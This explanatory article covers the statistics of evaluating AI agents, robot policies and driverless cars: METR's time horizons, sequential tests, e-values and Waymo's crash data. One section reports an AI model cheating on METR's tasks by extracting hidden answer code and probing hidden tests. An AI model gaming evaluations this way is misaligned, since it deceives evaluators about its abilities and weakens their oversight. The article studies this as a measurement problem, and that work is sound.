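METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It gets an interval by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval. For Opus 4.6, the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's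 *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

Drawing whole families and tasks avoids treating every attempt as independent, which would be a serious mistake here. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first suite. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

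### Which assumptions change the estimate

Until March 2026, METR's program subtracted from the likelihood a penalty that grew with the square of the slope. Such penalties are commonly used to stop a fit from following noise, but METR had not meant to include this one. It made every curve slightly too flat. When METR removed it, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

Strong agents pass most tasks, so their results mainly determine the upper part of the curve. If those results fix the success rate on one-hour tasks at 80%, a curve with a slope of 1 falls to 50% at 4 hours, and one with a slope of 0.9 falls to 50% at 4.7 hours. Weak agents fail most tasks, so their results mainly determine the lower part, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The penalty had therefore raised the horizons of strong agents and lowered those of weak ones.

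The mistake led METR (2026) to test its other modelling assumptions. In one test, it altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the agent's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. A failure has a surprisal of 10 bits if the curve gives it a probability of one in a thousand, but only 5.6 bits at one in fifty, so fitting the model to these failures flattens the whole curve. Removing them made the curve steeper, which brought the two horizons closer together.

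METR tried 11 alternatives to its curve. Some used one slope for all AI models, capped the success rate at 99.5%, or allowed more failures on easy tasks. Others gave less weight to very improbable results or used a method that assumes no formula, such as a rolling average. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

METR then left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the missing results. The curves with a shared slope predicted them best. Nguyen and Fithian reached the same conclusion with different checks, in which the shared slope beat METR's standard curve on 11 of 12 measures.

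The tasks and their recorded lengths mattered as much as the curve:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

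About 15% of the tasks are public, so an AI developer could have trained on them. Leaving them out changed the 50% horizon by only 5–10% for most models, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by several hours. Almost all of that drop came from five of the suite's 228 tasks, which are from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these five tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this kind of task.

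The correction for task lengths addresses errors in the recorded human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third of the task's true length and three times that length. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because tasks with upward errors are more likely to rank among the longest. METR added noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It warns that the result is very uncertain and that the true correction could be anywhere from nothing to a 60% reduction in the horizon.

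Every estimate in the table lies within the interval of 5 to 66 hours, but near the bottom, which might suggest that 12 hours is too high. However, METR also ignores failed human attempts, which lowers its estimate, because someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task would take them longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including these attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. METR left them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

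Growth rates are more robust than individual horizons. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation.

An error that grows with task length would affect the trend, and METR can't rule one out. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, but had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. With the new suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs.

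### Three ways to count a cheating run

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

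METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules. The last column of the table shows the success rate each estimate would imply on 16-hour tasks if the slope were 0.6, as it is for Opus 4.6.

| Cheating runs count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 45% |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 71% |
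| Successes | over 270 hours | not reported | over 84% |

The time horizon estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, but the success rates on 16-hour tasks differ by less than a factor of two. When the success rate falls this slowly as tasks get longer, a moderate change in success rates greatly changes the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

The three rules for scoring runs with cheating differ in what they assume the agent would have done without the loophole. Counting these runs as failures assumes that it would never have succeeded honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. Discarding them assumes that it would have succeeded as often as it did in the honest runs of the same task. Suppose that in six runs of a task the agent cheats four times, succeeds honestly once and fails honestly once. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts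 as failure, 50% if the runs with cheating are discarded and 83% if cheating counts as success.

None of these values of q is clearly right. If an agent cheats only when it is stuck, its q would be near 0, and discarding its cheating runs would overestimate its ability. If it cheats because that is quicker, it may well have been able to solve the task legitimately, and counting those runs as failures would underestimate it. An evaluator who only wants to know how often the agent, behaving normally, produces a legitimate solution doesn't need q. She can count cheating as failure, which is METR's usual rule.

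Discarding runs can remove whole tasks, because no data remain for a task if the agent cheats in all six of its runs. This happened to several long tasks that METR considered informative. The short tasks that remain can't replace them, because the agent passes nearly all of those, so they provide little information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. As a result, the upper limit of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

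None of the intervals accounts for the possibility that the scoring rule is wrong. The bootstrap starts from runs that METR has already scored, so every resampled dataset uses the same rule. More runs would narrow each interval, but the three estimates would still differ. All three rules also count undetected cheating as success.

An evaluator who had a probability distribution for q could combine the rules into a single interval, but the cheating runs don't show what q is. A better approach is to close the loophole and run the agent again, as in the experiments that moved the pill in the maze. This would show what the agent does when it can't cheat, as long as the fix doesn't make the task harder or easier. Rewording the instructions may also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often agents cheat.

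METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI, the model's developer, supplied those scores and also had to approve METR's post before publication. The conclusion may still be right, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

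### Beyond the longest task

METR's task suite no longer has enough hard tasks. METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in February, and in May added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours.

A horizon above this range depends on the shape of the curve where there are no data. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 37 hours if the slope is 1 and 66 hours if the slope is 0.6. The true success rate could also drop sharply just after 30 hours, for example because the agent loses track of long projects, and the suite's results would not show it. If an agent passed every task, there would be no finite estimate, because a longer horizon would always fit slightly better.

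Forecasters also extrapolate from past AI models to future ones. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits several trends to the horizons and compares their forecasts. A straight line on a logarithmic scale reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and a trend that curves upwards reaches it in November 2027, less than a year earlier. For a horizon of 125 years, the forecasts are July 2032 and December 2029, about two and a half years apart.

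In November 2026, METR extended its suite and published new estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks with much longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is well beyond the limit of the old suite, but if the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, they may have the same upward bias as the old ones.

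### Is human time the right scale?

*How to game the METR plot* suggests that the horizon may add little to an ordinary benchmark score. The mathematics partly supports this. If all AI models share one slope, the fitted horizon depends only on an agent's weighted average pass rate, so horizon and score rank agents in the same order. METR would partly agree, since it describes the horizon as a way to convert benchmark performance into an intuitive unit, though this leaves open whether human time is a good unit.

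Nguyen and Fithian tested this using the results of 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula, which relates a task's length to its difficulty for AI models, with a flexible curve fitted to the data. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on the chart need not represent equal progress, though Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

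The scale also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by sight. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and an AI model's success rate. Price should be a reasonable proxy for human time, and a METR researcher wrote that he still didn't know why there was no correlation.

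Critics have also objected to how few tasks and people METR used. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that determined most of the 2025 estimates. Since the topics were public, a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. In a discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR author replied that the team made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks are expensive to make.

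Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls METR's sample of people exceedingly small and biased. METR replies that these people are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. It adds that tasks in the original suite varied in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so moderate timing errors hardly affect the long-run trend. This reply is a good defence of the trend, but not of the claim that a particular agent has a 12-hour horizon.

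Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. A program can score all of them, none requires working with other agents, and few punish mistakes. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests on it. The November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

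Data from real work suggest that the difference is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal figures from Google and OpenAI to find the task length at which AI models succeed 80% of the time. It was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long people new to the task take, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even with a tenfold correction, the extrapolations would be three or four times longer than Naam's figures.

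The meaning of 80% is open to dispute. Suppose an agent always solves three quarters of one-hour tasks and never solves the rest. It is certain to solve a one-hour task of typical difficulty, but has a 75% chance of solving one chosen at random. According to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, METR's 80% horizon refers roughly to the typical task. In a reply to the post, a statistician who works with METR agreed that the random task is the right one to use. But METR's formula has no term for the difficulty of an individual task, so it averages over all tasks of a given length, and the resulting horizon should already be close to the one for a random task.

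Even an 80% horizon has limited use for work where mistakes have serious consequences. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

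## Comparing robot policies: when to stop the trials

Unlike another run of a coding agent, each trial of a physical robot takes several minutes of a person's time, because someone has to put every object back in place, watch the robot and record the result. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the feasible number at roughly 10 to 60 trials per setting. An evaluator would therefore like to stop as soon as it is clear which policy is better, but an ordinary p-value is calculated on the assumption that she fixed the number of trials in advance.

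### What a careful comparison takes

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Toyota Research Institute with a large behavior model, a robot policy that learns many tasks from human demonstrations. The model learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned it on one task at a time and compared it with a policy trained only on that task. The tasks for the two-armed robot ranged from turning a mug upright to coring and slicing an apple, which takes up to three minutes.

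Each policy had 50 physical trials or 200 simulated ones for each task and condition, for a total of 1,800 physical trials and over 47,000 simulated ones. On the physical robots, every policy ran once from the same starting scene, in random order, before the next scene was set up, so changes in lighting affected all the policies about equally. The operator recreated each scene by matching the live camera picture to a stored one, and didn't know which policy was running. This blinding mattered because the operator decided when a robot had been stuck long enough to end the trial. Other people rechecked about 27% of the physical trials and found a discrepancy of 2.3% in the recorded successes.

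Across all tasks, the fine-tuned model did better than the single-task policies, both in simulation and on real robots. It could also match them with a third to a fifth of the task-specific data. The results on individual tasks were less clear. Of 16 simulated tasks seen in training, the model did significantly better on three under familiar conditions, and on ten when the researchers changed conditions such as lighting, textures and camera positions.

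The sample sizes help explain why so few tasks gave a clear result. When success rates are near 50%, a single test at the 5% level with 50 trials per policy has 80% power only if the rates differ by at least about 28 percentage points. With 200 trials per policy, the difference has to be at least about 14 points. Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

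Running more trials does not remove every uncertainty. The researchers tested particular trained policies, and training again on the same data could produce better or worse ones. They also discovered after the evaluation that a coding error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating the physical trials would have cost too much, so they checked the effect in a smaller simulation. The error made little difference under familiar conditions, but the corrected model did better under changed ones. The simulator's time limit was also probably too short for one of the mug tasks. When the researchers cut the physical trials off at the same limit, the success rate fell to a level similar to that in the simulation.

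### Stopping at the first good p-value

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a robot succeeds more than half the time. After every trial she calculates the p-value under a success rate of 50%, and she stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. She can stop after five trials if all of them succeed (p = 0.031). Otherwise, she can still stop at 7 successes out of 8, 9 out of 11, 10 out of 13, and so on. The table shows how often she would wrongly conclude that the robot's success rate is above 50% when it is exactly 50%.

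| Maximum number of trials | One check at the end | A check after every trial |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 9.9% |
| 30 | 4.9% | 12.9% |
| 50 | 3.2% | 15.8% |

Each check alone has a false-positive rate below 5%, but a lucky streak can produce a false positive at any check, so the overall rate rises with the number of checks. With no maximum number of trials, it approaches 100%. Snyder and colleagues found the same problem in simulations that repeatedly applied Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates after a fixed number of trials.

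A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of planned checks (the Bonferroni correction). This keeps the error rate down but loses more power than necessary, because it ignores how much the checks overlap. For example, the data after 30 trials and after 31 are almost the same.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald published a better solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator names two success rates and updates the likelihood ratio between them after every trial. If the rates are 80% and 50%, a success multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and a failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After s successes and f failures, the ratio is

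$$\Lambda = 1.6^{\,s} \times 0.4^{\,f}$$

She stops and accepts the higher rate when Λ reaches an upper threshold, and accepts the lower rate when it reaches a lower one. If α is the tolerated probability of wrongly accepting the higher rate and β that of wrongly accepting the lower one, Wald's approximate thresholds are

$$\Lambda \ge \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Lambda \le \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

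With α at 5% and β at 20%, the thresholds for the likelihood ratio are 16 and 0.21. Six successes in a row end the test in favour of 80%, and two failures at the start end it in favour of 50%. The actual error rates are 4.9% and 14%, below the targets because the ratio jumps past the thresholds. The test takes about 8 trials on average if the true rate is 50% and about 11 if it is 80%. A test with a fixed number of trials needs 18 for nearly the same error rates.

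Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, when one of the two named rates is the true one, no other test with error rates this low needs fewer trials on average. But an evaluator rarely has two precise rates to compare.

### Betting against a claim

E-values allow her to test a whole range of rates, such as "at most 50%", without deciding when to stop. An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. One way to build e-values is to bet against the hypothesis. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.6 after each success and by 0.4 after each failure. If the true success rate is 50%, the expected multiplier is

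$$0.5 \times 1.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1$$

and for lower rates it is less than 1. So if the hypothesis is true, she can't expect to make money, and a large gain is evidence that it is false. Six successes in a row bring the stake to about 17 and seven bring it to about 27, past the threshold of 20 for a 5% error rate.

The threshold comes from Ville's inequality. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the stake *ever* reaches 1/α, however long the betting goes on, is at most α. In symbols, with M<sub>t</sub> for the stake after t trials,

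$$P(\text{there is a } t \text{ with } M_t \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

To see why, suppose many evaluators each start with a stake of 1, bet against a true hypothesis, and stop when their stake reaches 20. If more than one in twenty reached 20, their average holdings would be above 1, which fair or unfavorable bets can't produce. In this example the actual probability of reaching 20 is a little under 4%, because the stake jumps past 20.

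The guarantee holds whenever she stops, so she can look at the results after each trial, stop when she likes and add more trials later. The only condition on the betting is that she chooses each bet before she sees the result of that trial.

The choice of bet determines how quickly the stake grows. The multipliers 1.6 and 0.4 are the likelihood ratios for 80% against 50%. If the true rate is about 80%, the stake reaches 20 after about 17 trials on average. If the true rate is 60%, the hypothesis is still false, but the stake typically shrinks by 8% per trial and may never reach 20. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would suit a rate of 60%, but the stake would still grow by only about 2% per trial and take roughly 150 trials to reach 20.

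### Two policies with unknown success rates

Comparing two policies is harder, because the new one could be no better than the old one at any success rate. Snyder and colleagues designed a test for this called STEP. The evaluator chooses an error rate and a maximum number of trials, then runs both policies once per round. After each round, she needs only the number of successes for each policy to decide whether to stop. Before the trials begin, a computer works out which pairs of counts justify stopping. It includes as many pairs as it can while keeping the chance of a false verdict within a limit that rises evenly from zero to the chosen error rate. It checks this limit at about a hundred success rates that the two policies might share, because false verdicts are most likely when the policies are equally good. If the trials run out before the counts justify stopping, the test gives no verdict.

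They compared STEP with an older sequential test by the statistician Tze Leung Lai and an e-value method, on physical robots and in simulation. They had already run all the trials, so they calculated where each method would have stopped. They also generated 400 artificial series of results with the same success rates and averaged the stopping points. The ranges in the table cover the three methods and, for the towel and the spill, different maximum numbers of trials.

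| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy | Trials needed in the real series | Average in the artificial series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less or more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 17–23 | 19–32 |
| Cleaning a spill, with unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 7–14 | 14–24 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with more or less frequent clutter | 59% and 68% | 100 | no verdict | – |
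| Putting a carrot on a plate, two AI models | 68% and 76% | 100 | no verdict | – |
| Putting a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8% and 39% | 500 | 33–36 | 45–60 |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 125–192 | 184–233 |
| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225–417 | 266–410 |

The averages are usually higher than the figures from the real series, so the researchers were somewhat lucky with the order of their results. STEP would still have needed far fewer trials than they ran. For the three simulated tasks together, it would have needed 392 trials per policy instead of 1,500.

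The paper reports a saving of up to 32% relative to other sequential methods, such as Lai's test, which needed 578 trials for the same three tasks. Neither comparison shows how much an evaluator saves over a fixed test of the right size. An evaluator who knew the two success rates beforehand could have run a fixed test with about 17 trials per policy and had 80% power for the towel task. The practical advantage of a sequential test is that it doesn't require knowing those rates.

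Any method needs many trials to settle a close comparison. In the carrot task with clutter, the observed gap was 9 points after 100 trials of each setting. If that is the true gap, even a version of Wald's test that is given both success rates has only about a 50% chance of detecting it within 200 trials per setting, and needs about 500 for an 80% chance. A single test at the end would need about 350, by the usual approximation. A test that can stop early therefore needs more trials than a single final test when the evidence doesn't become clear early. At three minutes per trial, 500 trials of each of two policies would take 50 hours.

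The e-value method was about as fast as the others when the gap between success rates was large but often slower when it was small. In another comparison, with success rates of 61% and 83%, it needed 132 trials per policy, while STEP needed 61. It needs more trials because its guarantee holds for any number of them, and an evaluator who can run at most 200 won't use that flexibility.

Researchers have since extended these methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) allows partial credit instead of scoring each trial only as a success or failure, so the evaluator learns more from each one. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks several policies at once. When the evidence settles one comparison, it reassigns that comparison's share of the error budget to the others.

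### Stopping a language-model agent in the middle of a run

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the steps of a single run. A separate AI model, called a verifier, scores each step of a language-model agent's work. The method tests the hypothesis that the run will succeed. After each step, it divides the probability of the scores so far among failing runs by their probability among successful runs, and stops the run if this ratio gets too high.

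If the ratio were known exactly, Ville's inequality would give the threshold directly. But the researchers have to estimate the ratio from past runs with known outcomes, so they set the threshold using the highest ratio reached by each successful run in a second group of past runs. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, this method yields a threshold that stops at most a chosen share of successful runs, such as 5%. At these levels, the second group must contain at least 59 successful runs. The guarantee assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the old ones, so a new mix of tasks or an updated agent could invalidate it.

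Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with three agents, and reported that it controlled false alarms better and had more power than the alternatives they tried. On one dataset, it kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on how much the lost accuracy matters in the application.

Evaluators can also use e-values to choose tests as they go. *CELEUS* (2026) selects the most informative examples for people to label, and its error guarantee holds at every round, provided the AI model was fixed before the pool of examples was drawn. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets an auditor look for groups of cases on which a system does badly, without specifying the groups or the search strategy in advance.

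### Judging decisions without an answer key

All these methods need someone to determine which trials succeeded. This can't be observed directly when, for example, a coding agent keeps changing a website to get more people to use it, because any experiment gives only a noisy estimate of whether a change raised average use. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) estimates how many of an agent's decisions were correct in such cases.

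The method uses two series of e-values for each decision, one against the hypothesis that the decision was correct and one against the hypothesis that it wasn't. For the website, each comparison could involve one visitor to the new version and one to the old. In one version of the bet, the stake against the hypothesis that the change didn't help is multiplied by 1.44 if only the visitor to the new version clicks, by 0.64 if only the visitor to the old version clicks, and by 0.96 if both or neither do. If the change made no difference, the expected multiplier is never above 1.

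In the simplest case there is a fixed number of decisions M and a single e-value e<sub>i</sub> against the correctness of each. One of their upper bounds on the proportion of correct decisions is then

$$\hat\theta_U = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max(2 - e_i,\ 0)$$

A decision with an e-value of 1, which is no evidence either way, counts as fully correct, and one with an e-value of 2 or more counts as incorrect. If an agent made ten changes, six with an e-value of 1 and four above 2, the upper bound on the proportion of correct decisions is 60%. The bound holds on average because the e-value of a correct decision averages at most 1, so each correct decision among the M decisions adds at least 1/M on average. An incorrect decision can't add less than zero. In a single run, the bound can fall below the true proportion. For that case, Cho and colleagues construct confidence sets that contain the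 true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

These guarantees hold even when each decision depends on earlier ones and when someone stops the agent because its results look bad. The evaluator can even wait until after the run to choose how to weight the decisions. Most of the assumptions are mild: the run must end, the expected number of decisions must be finite, and the weights can't be negative. The demanding assumption is that, when the hypothesis it tests is true, each new e-value averages at most 1 given everything that has happened so far. This would fail if the new version of the website ran at the weekend and the old one on weekdays, and the agent could get credit for a difference caused by the weekend. Cho and colleagues' case study compares Claude Opus and Claude Haiku at speeding up a Python package, where the evaluator can run the old and new code under the same conditions.

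## Driverless cars: what miles without a failure show

A towel-folding robot fails often enough for an evaluator to measure its failure rate directly. But fatal crashes are so rare that even a very long test of a driverless car may not include one. The evaluator then has to work out how high the rate of fatal crashes could still be.

### The rule of three

Suppose every trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The evaluator rejects every value of p that makes this probability less than 5%, and the highest value she can't reject is her upper bound on the failure rate:

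$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. After 20, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula gives 13.9%.

The bound has a 95% confidence level. As with a p-value, this isn't the probability that the failure rate is below the bound.

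### 275 million miles to match human drivers

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this formula to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

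A car can be safer than the average human driver and still fail this test, which requires 275 million miles without a death. A car as safe as the average human driver would average three deaths over that distance and have a 5% chance of passing. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time.

A more realistic test allows some deaths and compares their number with how many human drivers would have caused. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car 20% safer than a human driver would have to drive about 11 billion miles for the test to detect the difference with 80% power. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the car about 99. Chance alone makes the car's total vary by about 10, the square root of 99, so the gap of 25 is just large enough to detect reliably. A car 5% safer would have to drive 215 billion miles.

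Showing a large improvement takes much less driving than showing a small one, but Kalra and Paddock's formula is unreliable for large improvements because it assumes that the number of deaths is roughly normally distributed. For a car that is 80% safer, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million needed even with no deaths. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, allowing at most two deaths.

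Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving before release, and recommended additional methods such as simulation. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the mileage needed. They found that every method had shortcomings and none could fully replace road tests.

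### Waymo's 271 million miles

Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million three months earlier. In that quarter it drove more than twice as far as Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet would in a year. It could do this because it had already released the cars to the public.

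Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes. The intervals use an exact Poisson calculation and treat the human benchmark as known.

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
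| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo then adjusts it for location, because its cars drive most in dense areas, where people crash more often. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that Waymo's mix of streets in San Francisco had an expected crash rate below the county average during early testing, but over 30% above it after the commercial launch.

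A second adjustment corrects for unreported crashes. Waymo has to tell the federal road safety agency about every crash with an alleged injury, while about 32% of injury crashes with human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises the benchmark for injuries, but not the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries.

These adjustments affect the size of the benefit. Without the adjustment for reporting, the injury benchmark would be about 700 crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74%. The number of injury crashes that Waymo claims to have avoided would fall from 841 to about 510. If the adjustment for location had raised the benchmark by 30% in every city, removing it as well would still leave a reduction of 66%. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to explain the whole difference.

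The reduction varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against a benchmark of 404, but 88 rear-end crashes, against a benchmark of 169. These totals include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, which is not significantly different from the benchmark of 13.

Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison, based on 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the comparison found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The 2026 figures use the same methods over more miles. Waymo also describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which addresses the objection that the average human driver has an older car. Compared with recent models driven by people, Waymo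 had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury.

Most of this research comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so anyone can check the calculations. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, point out that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. They knew of no other company that had released enough data for the same comparison.

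### Are there enough miles for a claim about deaths?

The mileage supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets in these cities, but not yet a similar claim about deaths. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category.

Waymo's count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes it has confirmed as serious were fatal. The true number could be higher, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash and some reports may not have arrived. If none was fatal, the upper bound is 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and if one was, it is 1.75. Even with no fatal crashes, Waymo's record would barely show that it is no worse than the 2024 US average of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, and would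 narrowly fail to show this against the 2013 average of 1.09.

The national average is also a poor benchmark for Waymo. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts people killed, while Waymo counts its own vehicles involved in crashes. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a company's crashed vehicles per mile with all drivers' crashes per mile would therefore make the company look worse than it is.

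Waymo's cars plausibly have 95% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, the same reduction as for serious crashes, since the cars don't drink or get distracted. But this assumes that fatal crashes fall in proportion to serious ones. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the simulations are.

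If the true reduction in deaths is 80%, Waymo needs 580 million miles to show it and has driven nearly half of them. At its recent pace, it would reach that total in about a year and a half. Waymo plans to publish a comparison once a power analysis indicates that it has enough miles. This is better than publishing as soon as the result looks good, which would raise the chance of a false positive, as it does in robot trials.

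### When a mile counts as a trial

The rule of three assumes that every mile has the same probability of failure and that miles are independent. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) accept these assumptions as a reasonable approximation for a finished car in unchanging conditions, but point out that developers keep updating their cars and moving them to new places.

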